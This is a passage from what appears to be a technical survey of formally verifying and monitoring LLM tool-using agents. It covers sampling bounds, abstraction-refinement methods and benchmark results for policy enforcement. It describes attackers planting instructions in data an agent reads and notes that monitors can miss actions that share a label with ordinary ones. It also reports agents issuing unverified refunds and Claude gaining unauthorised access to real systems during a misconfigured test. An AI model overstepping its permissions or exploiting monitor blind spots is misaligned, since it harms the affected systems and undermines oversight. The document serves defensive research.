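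A stricter comparison does not help, because the program is exactly right everywhere except at the wall. Separate test runs help only by adding to the total number of runs. If a language model writes the program from 40 runs and the test uses 40 new ones, the chance that both sets miss the wall is the same as for a single set of 80. Aguilar Martín also proves that no score based only on the sampled inputs can distinguish the program with the wall from the one without it. Any reason to prefer the one with the wall has to come from a specification or prior knowledge.

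Even a sample that shows the behaviour may not be enough for a model to write the correct rule. GPT-5.x models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts when the sample contained contacts with the wall or with a similar stop on a pendulum. But when the obstacle was a two-dimensional region, none of 156 programs contained the correct rule, although their samples included contacts with it.

The formula for missing an event applies directly to models of agents, since its proof requires only independent runs and an event with a fixed probability. It gives the 86% chance, calculated earlier, that 30 conversations with the prompt-only refund agent contain no violation. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation that occurs in 0.5% of conversations, the shop needs about 600 recordings. If the violation occurs in one in 10,000 conversations, the shop needs about 30,000. Even then, it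 may see only one example, which is far too little to estimate a probability.

For recorded agent runs, however, the assumption of independence is often doubtful. Aguilar Martín gives a more general form, in which the probability of missing the event is the product of the terms 1 − rᵢ, where rᵢ is the probability that run i shows the event given that no earlier run did. The overall frequency of the event no longer determines this product. Conditions may also change after the recording. If attackers begin planting text in order notes only after the shop has recorded its runs, every rᵢ was zero during recording, and no number of runs would have revealed the event.

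The results about the harm done by omissions transfer less well to tool-using agents. They depend on a planner that searches for high rewards and therefore finds the place where its model is wrong. A model used only to estimate an agent's risk has no such planner, so omitting a behaviour may do little harm if that behaviour stays rare. An attacker who looks for actions that a monitor does not recognise could find the model's errors as the planner does. Aguilar Martín's experiments used three simulated physical systems and no tool-using agents, so they do not show how often this happens.

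Enforcing the learned model, as in the third view, limits the damage from omissions, but only for actions that the labels distinguish. If an unseen behaviour has the same label, such as "run a command", as an ordinary one, the monitor does not detect that it is new.

### Changes after the check

A labelling that was sound on the day of the check may stop being sound later. How much work a change causes depends on how the developer obtained the model:

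| Change | Language model left unconstrained | Model learned from runs | Enforced policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| new language model or prompt | proof still holds | record new runs | proof still holds |
| new tool | add it to the model and search again | record new runs | block it until the policy covers it |
| new code behind an existing tool | check the label again | record new runs | check the label again |

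The first row applies when ordinary code assigns the labels. If a language model assigns them, replacing that model or changing its prompt can change the error rate, so the developer has to measure it again.

Language models choose tools largely by their names and descriptions, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes, so changing a tool's description may change how often an agent uses it, even if the tool's code stays the same. A learned Markov chain would then be out of date, but a proof that allows any choice of tool would still hold.

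The opposite case, where the code changes but the description doesn't, is harder to notice. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) recommends that developers update descriptions whenever they change the code, and that agents stop using a tool that departs from its description. For a tool on the developer's own machine, the harness can store a fingerprint of the checked code and block any other version. For a tool on someone else's server, the harness can compare only the description, so a code change may go unnoticed until the tool does something unexpected.

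An action's effect can also depend on the environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which Claude was supposed to be in a simulation without internet access. Because of a configuration mistake, the test environment was connected to the internet, and Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems. Labelling those actions "simulated attack" would have been wrong even if the tools' code had been exactly what the developers expected.

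## Can a violation found in the model be dismissed as spurious?

Suppose every label is correct and a search of the model still finds a path to an unverified refund. The developer has to find out whether the agent could follow that path. For a device driver, the developer can usually tell from the program's code. An agent's language model, however, might be able to take every step on the path but hardly ever do so.

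### Three reasons why a path may not occur

| Why the path does not occur | Example | What would prove it | Can classical CEGAR remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the harness forbids a step | the verification flag is off, so the harness refuses the refund | the harness code | yes |
| the tools or their surroundings make a step impossible | the payment service rejects a second refund for the same order | the service's code or a reliable specification | yes |
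| the language model is unlikely to choose a step | the prompt says to verify customers first | a low probability proves nothing here | no |

Classical CEGAR may remove a transition only after proving that the real system cannot make it. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies the same standard to physical machines controlled by software.

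A proof that a violation is spurious can rest on the harness code, or on facts about a tool if those facts are true. Suppose the payment service rejects a second refund only within 24 hours of the first. A model that never allows a second refund then leaves out refunds that can happen later, and a proof based on that model may dismiss a real violation.

An arrow in the model means a step is possible, so a low probability is no reason to delete it. A shop that can tolerate rare violations needs a different requirement, one that limits their probability, and a different kind of check.

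### Why an unlikely call stays in the model

The prompt-only refund agent can issue an unverified refund because its language model gives every token a positive probability. This follows from the *softmax* function, which turns the language model's score zᵢ for each token i into a probability:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential of any finite number is positive, so a softmax over finite logits gives every token a positive probability. The probability of a tool call is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so it is positive too.

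Suppose a refund call takes ten tokens. After a prompt that forbids the call, the language model gives the first token a probability of 10⁻⁹ and each of the other nine a probability of 0.9. The whole call has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. Computers round extremely small probabilities to zero, but a developer who relied on this rounding would have to show that it happens after every possible transcript.

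A sampler can also be designed to give some tokens a probability of exactly zero. *Top-k sampling* does this by keeping only the k most probable tokens at each step. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, use a similar restriction to make text generation small enough for a model checker. They found that language models typically choose from only a few tokens at each step, though not always the same ones. Their results apply to the restricted generator, so they hold for an agent only if its sampler discards the same tokens.

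Top-k sampling does not rule out the refund call even for such an agent, because the first token of the call may rank 500th after one customer's message and second after another's.

The harness can instead restrict the language model's output to a list of permitted calls, and leave *refund* off the list while the flag is off. The call's probability is then exactly zero, whatever the customer writes. Because the harness code enforces this restriction, the path belongs in the first row of the table.

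For small neural networks, researchers can sometimes prove that the network never chooses a given action. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes a method by Vinzent and colleagues that accounts for a network's choices when building a predicate abstraction. The method needs full access to the network, a formal model of the task and handwritten predicates. An agent that talks to customers has no formal model of its task, and its language model is far larger than the networks in that work.

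### What 1,000 clean runs show

The earlier bound of about 0.3% for 1,000 clean conversations follows from the probability of seeing no violation, which is (1 − p)ⁿ for n independent conversations with a violation rate of p. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is close to 3/n for large n. Medical researchers use this approximation, called the *rule of three*, for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 and warns that seeing no cases does not show a treatment is harmless.

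*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. For the shop, a subgroup could be the conversations in which an attacker has planted text in the order notes. If only ten of the 1,000 test conversations contained such text, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 26% for that group, so the overall bound of 0.3% is compatible with a violation in a quarter of attacked conversations.

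The bound also holds only for the tested language model, prompt, tools and mix of customers. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) likewise define a failure probability for a model together with a stated distribution of prompts. They measured how often twelve language models produced extremely long output, and for ten of them also how often the output was extremely repetitive. The estimates varied substantially with both the prompt distribution and the model, and the researchers warn against reading them as failure rates in real use.

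Showing that violations occur in fewer than one conversation in a million takes about three million conversations without a violation. *Importance sampling* can estimate such probabilities with far fewer runs. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) alter a language model's weights until a rare output becomes common. They then sample from the altered model and weight each rare output y by p(y)/q(y), where p(y) and q(y) are its probabilities under the original and altered models.

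Suppose the altered model issues an unverified refund in 1% of runs, and each of these runs is a million times less likely under the original model. A sample of 1,000 runs then contains about ten violations, each with a weight of 10⁻⁶, so the estimated violation rate for the original model is 10 × 10⁻⁶ / 1,000 = 10⁻⁸. If the shop sampled the original model directly, it would need about 100 million runs to see one violation.

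Yang and colleagues tested their method on events with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. For GPT-2 Small and events rarer than 10⁻⁷, 128 samples per estimate gave an average 95th-percentile error of 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. Their larger model had only 2.6 billion parameters. The estimate is also not an upper bound, because it can be far too low if the altered model rarely produces one of the ways the event can happen.

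Other methods don't alter the model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and devote more of the sampling to partial outputs that seem likely to lead to the rare event. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a small test to sets of queries up to 1,000 times as large.

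All these methods estimate a small positive number, which suits a requirement that allows rare violations. Dantas and colleagues give the example of a requirement that an agent's probability of accessing data without authentication be less than 0.01. In their review, they found no study that applied a standard probabilistic model checker to agents' plans in this way.

### How TriCEGAR builds its model

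*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a refinement loop for agents that uses recorded runs in place of the concrete system. The loop is meant to spare developers from defining states by hand, as they have to in AgentGuard.

At each tool call, the system records the tool, its arguments, its result and the current values of variables the developer selected. For a coding agent, these variables might include the issue it is working on, whether the tests pass, and how many steps it has taken.

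A *predicate tree* then sorts the snapshots into abstract states. Each branching point is a yes-or-no question, such as "has the agent taken more than ten steps?" or "do the tests pass?", and each leaf is one abstract state. The questions can be about numbers, flags and whether a collection is empty. The prototype does not yet support questions about the meaning of text.

The system chooses each question by how much it helps to predict the agent's next action. Let B be a set of snapshots and p_a the share of them in which the next action is a. The uncertainty about the next action is the entropy

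H(B) = −Σₐ pₐ log₂ pₐ

A question π divides B into B₀, where the answer is no, and B₁, where it is yes. Its *information gain* is the average reduction in entropy:

IG(B, π) = H(B) − (|B₀|/|B|) H(B₀) − (|B₁|/|B|) H(B₁)

Suppose the log of the original refund agent contains 100 snapshots. In 50 of them the flag is off, and the next action is *lookup* 25 times and *verify identity* 25 times. In the other 50 the flag is on, and the next action is *lookup* 25 times and *refund* 25 times. The entropy of the next action is 1.5 bits for the whole set and 1 bit for each half, so splitting on the flag gains 0.5 bits. The algorithm that builds the tree keeps splitting on the question with the highest gain until no question gains more than a set minimum.

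This rule favours questions that predict common behaviour, which may not be the ones that matter for safety. Suppose 1% of the prompt-only refund agent's snapshots before verification come after planted text, and the next action is a refund in 40% of these and 0.1% of the rest. If the text affects nothing else, a question about it gains only 0.024 bits. The tree may never include this question, even though the answer changes the risk of a refund by a factor of 400.

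Next, the system builds an MDP whose states are the leaves of the tree and whose actions are the tools. Like AgentGuard, it estimates the transition probabilities from observed frequencies, and the model omits transitions that are not in the log. Storm then computes the highest probability of success and the lowest probability of failure over all ways of choosing tools. The lowest probability of failure is a poor warning signal for a safety rule. The prompt-only refund agent, for example, can always avoid a violation by verifying the customer first, so its lowest probability of failure is zero however often it actually breaks the rule.

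### When the log does not contain a path

The system also stores the recorded runs in a *trie*, a tree in which runs share a branch until they differ. In the intended loop, this trie takes the place of the replay on the concrete system:

1. Check the requirement on the model. If it holds, report it as verified under the current abstraction.
2. Otherwise, look up the counterexample in the trie. If a recorded run matches it, report a real violation.
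3. If no run matches, treat the counterexample as spurious. Split the abstract states responsible, using the question with the highest information gain.
4. Rebuild the model from the log and repeat, until no question helps enough or the model reaches a size limit.

Every arrow in the model comes from a recorded step, so a counterexample lacks support only if no single recorded run contains its arrows in that order. Refinement should examine such paths, but a path missing from the log may still be possible.

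One version of the refund agent has the flag in its harness, and the other has the rule only in its prompt. If the shop records 30 conversations with each and sees no violation, which is likely even for the prompt-only agent, the two logs may be identical. In both logs, some runs begin with a lookup, and others go from a lookup to a refund after the customer has passed verification. A model with one state per tool joins these steps into the path start, lookup, refund, which skips verification.

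No recorded run contains this path, so the loop marks it as spurious for both agents. If the loop then splits the *lookup* state by whether verification has succeeded, neither model has an arrow from an unverified lookup to a refund, and the loop reports both agents as verified. This is correct for the agent with the flag, but the other agent can follow the path that the loop dismissed.

Koohestani and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They call their notion of spuriousness "evidence-based" and use it to decide where to refine. They guarantee that if the requirement holds in the model, every observed trace satisfies it, but not that unobserved runs do. A program that checked each run in the log could establish the same guarantee without a model. The model can still help estimate probabilities and recognise unusual runs.

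### The file-agent test

The January 2026 prototype builds the tree and the MDP, computes the probabilities and flags unusual runs, but it does not yet carry out the loop. Koohestani and colleagues leave the probabilistic refinement to future work.

To flag unusual runs, the prototype multiplies the probabilities of all the transitions in a run and raises an alarm if the logarithm of the product is unusually low compared with earlier runs. A long run scores low simply because its product has more factors. If every transition has a probability of 0.8, the product is about 0.1 after ten steps and 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ after 100. The proposed solution for monitoring during a run is therefore to compare runs only at the same number of steps.

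The anomaly detection system was demonstrated on an agent that reads and writes files. The 1,000 baseline traces contained random file operations and varied in length and in the ratio of reads to writes. Another 1,000 test traces contained deliberate anomalies, such as extreme lengths, unbalanced reading and writing, and malformed file paths. The system detected anomalies in length and in the read-write ratio, but it also raised many false alarms about the ratio.

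Koohestani and colleagues suggest that some abstract states group together behaviour that differs too much, and expect refinement to fix this. That is plausible, but the prototype has no refinement, so the test cannot confirm it. The test also measured only how well the system recognises unusual runs, which don't always break rules and aren't the only runs that can.

### Testing a counterexample on new runs

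An older method, LAR, tests a counterexample on new runs instead of looking for it in the log. Wang, Sun and colleagues developed it in *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement* (2016) for systems such as water treatment plants, which are also too complicated to model by hand. The probability of reaching a bad state must be at most r. LAR learns a Markov chain from logs, and if the chain violates this requirement, a model checker returns a set of paths whose total probability exceeds r.

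LAR then runs the real system repeatedly and counts how many runs follow one of these paths. After n runs with d hits, it computes the ratio

(p₁/p₀)ᵈ × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))ⁿ⁻ᵈ

where p₀ = r − δ and p₁ = r + δ for some small margin δ. The ratio compares how well the two probabilities explain the results. LAR dismisses the counterexample when the ratio becomes small enough, reports it as genuine when the ratio becomes large enough, and otherwise continues with another run. The two cut-offs depend on the error rates that the user accepts.

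Suppose the shop allows unverified refunds in at most 1% of conversations, with a margin of 0.5 percentage points and error rates of 5%. LAR would dismiss the counterexample after 292 runs without a hit. Each hit would raise that number by about 110. Three hits in the first 30 runs would be enough to report a genuine violation.

In LAR, "spurious" means that the paths are too rare in the real system to violate the requirement. Samples can reasonably support that conclusion, with stated error rates. But deleting the paths would still be wrong in a model that is supposed to show everything the agent can do.

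LAR also tests only the counterexamples that its model produces. If the learned chain omits a dangerous behaviour and therefore meets the requirement, there is no counterexample to test. Wang and colleagues say that the result in that case depends on the model being correct, since their guarantee needs an unlimited number of traces.

### Counterexamples made of many paths

If the concrete system is a known program with known probabilities, a tool can decide whether a violation is spurious without sampling. *Probabilistic CEGAR* (Hermanns, Wachter and Zhang, 2008) extends the classical loop to requirements such as "the probability of reaching a bad state is at most 3%". One path is usually not enough to violate such a requirement, so a counterexample has to be a way of making the model's choices that gives the bad paths a total probability above the limit.

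Their program lists these paths from most to least probable. For each one, a solver determines whether the concrete system can follow it. The program then compares the limit with two totals:

- If the possible paths found so far already exceed the limit, the counterexample is genuine.
- If the possible paths plus everything not yet listed stay within the limit, the counterexample is spurious.
- Otherwise, the program lists more paths or refines the model.

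Suppose the limit is 1% and the model contains three bad paths with probabilities of 0.8%, 0.5% and 0.2%, for a total of 1.5%. If the solver shows that the first path is impossible, at most 0.7% remains and the counterexample is spurious. If only the third path is impossible, 1.3% remains and the counterexample is genuine, provided that the remaining paths are possible from the same initial state, since each run has only one.

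When a path is impossible, the program uses interpolation to find a new predicate, as BLAST does. In one toy example, the true probability of an error is 10%, but the first model gave 100%. The most probable path to the error was impossible, and the predicate that ruled it out was enough to prove that the probability is at most 30%.

In general, this method gives only an upper bound on a probability. If that bound exceeds the limit, we can't tell from it how much of the excess comes from the abstraction.

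### Lower and upper bounds from a game

*A Game-based Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2010) calculates both a lower and an upper bound. An abstraction of an MDP contains two kinds of choice. The system chooses an action, and the abstraction leaves open which concrete state in the cell the system is in. Ordinary abstraction mixes the two, whereas this method separates them into a game in which player 1 picks a concrete state from the cell and player 2 picks an action available in that state.

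We can work through a small example with the refund agent. A fraudster asks for a refund on someone else's order, and the agent may check the fraudster's identity by email or by postcode, once. The check can wrongly report a match, in which case the harness pays. The probability of a wrong match depends on the age of the account:

| Account | Check by email | Check by postcode |
|---|---|---|
| old | 1% | 4% |
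| new | 2% | 10% |

Suppose a single cell contains both old and new accounts, and the shop wants the risk to be at most 5% whichever check the agent chooses. The maximum risk over the agent's choices is 4% for old accounts and 10% for new ones. Player 1 picks the account with the smaller maximum to get the lower bound and the account with the larger maximum to get the upper bound, which gives an interval from 4% to 10%.

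The 5% limit lies inside this interval, so the model is too coarse to establish whether the requirement holds. The two bounds come from different accounts, which shows where to split the cell. After the split, the maximum is exactly 4% for old accounts, which meets the requirement, and exactly 10% for new accounts, which violates it.

The minimum over the agent's choices has its own interval, from 1% to 2%. Mixing the two kinds of choice would give only a single interval, from 1% to 10%. That interval would not show how much of the uncertainty comes from the agent's freedom, which no refinement can remove, and how much comes from the coarse cell.

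Kattenbelt and colleagues repeat this process until the bounds are close enough. The process always ends for a finite system. In one test on a protocol that assigns network addresses, it reduced about 2.1 million states to 855 while keeping the relative difference between the bounds below 0.01%.

A game of this kind, applied to an agent, could limit the risk from unreliable tools, whatever the language model does. It would not help with the prompt-only refund agent, because player 2 could choose *refund*. The game lacks information about how likely the language model is to choose each action.

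*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows what form this information would have to take. For each abstract state ŝ and action a, it requires bounds that hold for every concrete state s in the cell:

π_L(ŝ, a) ≤ π(s, a) ≤ π_U(ŝ, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability that the agent chooses a in s. For the planted text, the bounds on the probability of an unverified refund would be 0.1% and 40%. This wide gap would indicate a cell that needs splitting, while a learned Markov chain gives only the average of 0.5%.

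The upper bound would let a proof use the claim that the language model is unlikely to choose the violating action. If the bound were one in a million for each step, the probability of a violation in a conversation of at most 20 steps would be at most 20 in a million. But the bound has to hold for every transcript in the cell, including any that an attacker might write. Sampling ordinary conversations cannot establish that, and researchers have so far calculated such bounds only for much smaller networks.

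### Querying a language model in every state

For some small tasks, a program can avoid the problem by querying the language model for its action in every reachable state. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* describes a tool that does this, published by Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb in October 2025.

The user supplies an MDP that describes the task completely, and the tool follows the language model's choices from the initial state. If a reply contains no valid action, the tool can use a default. Fixed random seeds make the language model give the same reply to the same prompt, so each state has exactly one action and the result is a Markov chain. Storm then calculates the exact probability of failure.

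The researchers tested five small language models on three tasks. In the first, a taxi must not run out of fuel. In the second, a character crosses a frozen lake with holes in the ice and often slips sideways. In the third, a trader must not go bankrupt. The table gives the probability of failure, with a conventionally trained reinforcement learning agent for comparison:

| Model | Taxi | Frozen lake | Trader |
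|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0% | 98% | no result within 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 97% | 15% |
| Gemma 3n | 100% | 96% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| reinforcement learning | 0% | 18% | 0% |

Mistral's perfect result on the lake is less impressive than it looks, because the character avoids falling in without ever reaching the goal. Its chain contains only four states, and a path from the start to the goal has to visit at least seven squares. These models are also much weaker than current ones, so the failure rates matter less than the method.

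In these tasks, a developer can remove a path on the grounds that the language model would not choose it, because the tool has queried the model for its action in every reachable state and the action in each state is fixed. This result holds only for the tested prompts and seeds, and others could produce different actions.

The method does not extend to agents with long histories, because their next action depends on the whole transcript and each possible history would need its own query. If every step could return any of ten observations, a 20-step conversation would have 10²⁰ possible histories. At one query per second, roughly the speed of Llama 3.2 on the trading task, querying them all would take about three trillion years. DeepSeek-R1 needed more than four hours for the 17 states of the frozen lake.

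The tool also needs a complete model of the environment, and nobody has a list of everything a customer might write. Sampling without fixed seeds would add another difficulty. The researchers suggest that access to the language model's token probabilities might allow exact checks of random choices too. But if an agent samples from its full vocabulary, the model being checked would then again include every call that the harness accepts, along with its probability.

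A developer could apply this method to the refund agent by having the harness discard the transcript and write a new prompt at each step from a few stored facts, such as the flag, the last tool and the order's status. There would then be few enough possible prompts to query the language model on all of them. But the agent could no longer read the customer's messages, and putting them back into the prompt would again make the number of possible prompts too large.

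## How much detail is worth its cost?

Putting customers' messages into the state makes an agent's model far too large to search. Even a yes-or-no question can double the number of states, so each one added takes more computing time and data. But if a model leaves out a question that matters, the search returns false alarms, paths that no run can follow. A monitor built on that model also blocks legitimate actions, which leaves some tasks unfinished.

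### How a model grows

With k predicates there are up to 2ᵏ cells. An arrow may lead from any cell to any cell, which allows up to 4ᵏ transitions. The last column shows how thinly 10,000 recorded steps would spread over the cells:

| Predicates | Cells | Transitions | Recorded steps per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 2,500 |
| 5 | 32 | 1,024 | about 310 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1 million | about 10 |
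| 20 | about 1 million | about 1 trillion | 0.01 |

A symbolic checker works with formulas, so it seldom has to list the cells. The statement that *verified* changes only when *verify identity* succeeds is one short formula, whether the model has two cells or a million. This advantage shrinks when predicates depend on each other, because the checker then needs a solver to work out how each program step affects each combination of them. SLAM approximates this calculation to save time, and *SLAM2* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2010) explains that the approximation can prevent SLAM from removing a false alarm.

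The probabilities in a model learned from runs must be estimated from data. Estimating a transition probability near 50% to within five percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes about 385 visits to the cell. If runs visited all cells equally often, this would take about 12,000 steps for 32 cells and 394,000 for 1,024 cells. Real runs visit cells unevenly, and the cells next to a violation are often among the least visited.

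With too little data, ProbGuard's smoothing formula can give a transition a low probability even if it was the only one observed from that cell. Suppose a cell has ten recorded visits, all followed by the same next cell, and the developer has ruled out none of the 1,024 possible next cells. The formula then gives the observed transition a probability of 11/1,034, or about 1%.

Each additional agent multiplies the number of cells again, so two agents with 1,024 cells each have about a million joint cells. Dantas and colleagues report that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, and that neither of the two multi-agent studies in their review models the agents as separate, concurrent systems. A monitor that enforces a fixed automaton avoids most of this growth because it follows only the current run and does a constant amount of work per action.

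### Tracking only what the requirement needs

A developer can keep models small by building a separate one for each requirement. If the shop has ten requirements and each needs two predicates of its own, ten separate models have 40 cells in total, while a single model with all 20 predicates could have about a million.

*A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* describes this approach. For each rule, SLAM copies the program's branches and loops exactly but keeps only the few facts about data that the rule needs. One predicate was enough for the refund rule.

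A tool can sometimes gain precision without adding a predicate. An example in *SLAM2* sets x to y, adds 1 to x, and then tests whether x = y + 2. Suppose the model tracks only the predicate x = y + 2. The older engine abstracted each statement separately. The predicate is false after the first assignment, but that alone doesn't determine whether it is still false after x grows by 1, so the model allows a path on which the test succeeds. To rule out that path, the older engine would need x = y + 1 as a second predicate. The newer engine treats the two assignments as one step, calculates that x is now y + 1, and rules out the path with the original predicate alone.

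### Why rare violations make false alarms expensive

Suppose one run in 1,000 contains a violation, and a monitor catches every violation but also raises an alarm on 5% of safe runs. In 1,000 runs, it raises one true alarm and 0.05 × 999 ≈ 50 false ones. A reviewer who dismissed every alarm would be right about 98% of them but miss every violation. The monitor would need a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to raise one false alarm for each true one.

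A low false-alarm rate is harder to reach over long runs. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run of 50 actions is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%.

Current classifiers would still raise many more false alarms than correct ones if hazardous actions were rare. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) tested 22 hosted models that decide whether a coding agent's action matches a rule such as "permanently deletes data". Eight of them detected 85–90% of hazards with false-positive rates of 1.2–2.7%. If one action in 1,000 were hazardous, these rates would give roughly 13 to 32 false alarms for each hazard caught. Each action has to pass many rules, so the study also measures how often at least one rule interrupts a harmless action. Adding detail to the rules, in the form of examples and counterexamples, reduced these interruptions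 for 21 of 23 models and improved detection for 22.

The trade-off is different for a search before deployment, which reports a spurious path once rather than in every run that resembles it. A developer can remove that false alarm permanently by refining the model. The total work therefore depends on how many spurious paths there are, which Xavier and colleagues did not measure for Agentproof.

### Changing a threshold and adding detail

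A developer who gets too many false alarms can raise the monitor's threshold, but this also lets more attacks through. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) measured the exchange for a policy based on risk scores, using 1,093 adversarial requests and 555 legitimate ones:

| Risk threshold | Adversarial requests stopped | Legitimate requests denied |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 99.9% | 89.9% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 37.7% |
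| 60 | 83.0% | 18.6% |
| 75 | 74.6% | 4.7% |
| 90 | 73.7% | 3.6% |

No threshold in this table does well on both measures, because many legitimate and adversarial requests get similar scores. The same problem occurred in ProbGuard's driving tests. Separating the two kinds of request requires information that the score does not contain.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest measurement of how much such information helps. It compares two policies in the same monitor, FORGE, on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, messaging, travel and banking tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data an agent reads. The coarse policy labels everything the agent has seen, and once that includes untrusted text, the monitor blocks every consequential action. The finer policy checks whether the user requested the particular action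 and where its target came from.

With GPT-4o, the agent completed 83.7% of tasks without FORGE, 33.2% under the coarse policy and 62.5% under the finer one. Attack success fell from 14.1% without FORGE to 0.6% under the coarse policy and 0.9% under the finer one. The extra detail therefore raised task completion by nearly 30 percentage points with almost no loss of security. Runs were also faster, averaging 7.7 seconds under the finer policy and 10.2 under the coarse one. But the agent still completed a quarter fewer tasks under the finer policy than without FORGE.

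### Tasks lost and gained

Other measurements on AgentDojo show smaller losses. Progent, which checks each tool call against rules about its arguments, reduced GPT-4o's completion rate from 79.4% to 76.3%, according to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026). *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports a loss for Claude Sonnet 4.6 of 13.9 percentage points under strict enforcement and 8.6 when a simulated person could approve some of the denied actions.

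*Sapien* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes a new policy for each task, mostly as deterministic checks on the order and arguments of tool calls. In tests with Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash, agents completed one to five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks than they did without a policy. On 20 longer tasks from another benchmark, Toolathlon, the four models together succeeded in 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 without a policy.

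The coarser alternative in these tests was a list of permitted tools for each task. It did worse on the longer tasks because it had to allow or forbid each tool completely. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to carry out a to-do list that had arrived by email. The permitted tools excluded *send email* as too risky, so the agent could not send a reply that the to-do list required. Sapien waited until the agent had read the to-do list before deciding whether to allow email, then allowed it only to the person who had sent the to-do list.

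The details in a check or policy can also be wrong. One of Sapien's checks required a booking at the "London Luxury Hotel", the name in the user's request, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* replayed the benchmark's correct solutions without a language model and reported six false denials in 97 tasks. Five involved inviting a person whose email address appeared only on a web page, a source the policy did not allow.

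In customer service tests, enforcement often increases the number of completed tasks. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, added four coded checks to the airline tasks of τ²-Bench, and Palumbo and colleagues translated the airline's policy into FORGE rules:

| Study | Language model | Success without checks | Success with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 29.6% | 42.0% |
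| Reddy and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 81.0% |

The scoring explains much of the difference from AgentDojo. τ²-Bench compares the final database with the correct one, so a forbidden cancellation fails the task. The airline's tools carry out such a cancellation without an error message, and blocking it gives the agent a chance to recover. Reddy and colleagues found no benefit from a second check where the tools already reject forbidden requests, as in τ²-Bench's retail tasks.

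They also counted how often each check was right by comparing the blocked calls with the correct solution. The check on cancellations blocked 161 calls, all correctly. The check on baggage blocked 42, but 40 of these were wrongly blocked, since the correct solution makes them. An average over all checks would hide this difference. Both checks are deterministic, but the baggage check encodes its rule wrongly.

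### The verifier tax

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) asked whether blocking unsafe actions leads to safely completed tasks. They ran 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, three times with each combination of two small language models and three agent designs, for 2,970 runs. In the first design, the agent calls tools directly. In the second, a planner proposes a step, an actor turns it into a tool call, and a verifier approves or rejects the call. The third design also gives the verifier the domain's safety rules.

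The verifier is the same language model with a different prompt, so these results apply to a fallible check rather than a coded rule. After three rejections in one turn, the harness executes the last proposal anyway, but this happened in fewer than 1.5% of the runs with a verifier.

A run counts as a safe success if it reaches the correct final state without breaking a safety rule on the way. The table compares the first and third designs:

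| Language model and domain | Success, no verifier | Success, verifier with rules | Safe success, no verifier | Safe success, verifier with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The verifier did not reduce the rate of safe success, which was already close to zero without it, but agents with the verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. For GLM-4-9B's airline runs, the 95th percentile of token use rose from 129,000 to 335,000. The paper also reports that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of unsafe actions, but this figure is hard to interpret because the paper describes it once as a share of proposed actions and once as a share of runs.

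Longer runs improved success but not safety. By turn 5, GPT-OSS-20B had completed 16.0% of the airline tasks without a verifier and 9.3% with one, but the gap had closed by the end. GLM-4-9B kept completing more tasks up to turn 30. In a separate test of GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, raising the limit from 15 to 30 turns increased success from 3.2% to 5.2%, and raising it to 80 brought no further gain. Safe success stayed near zero throughout.

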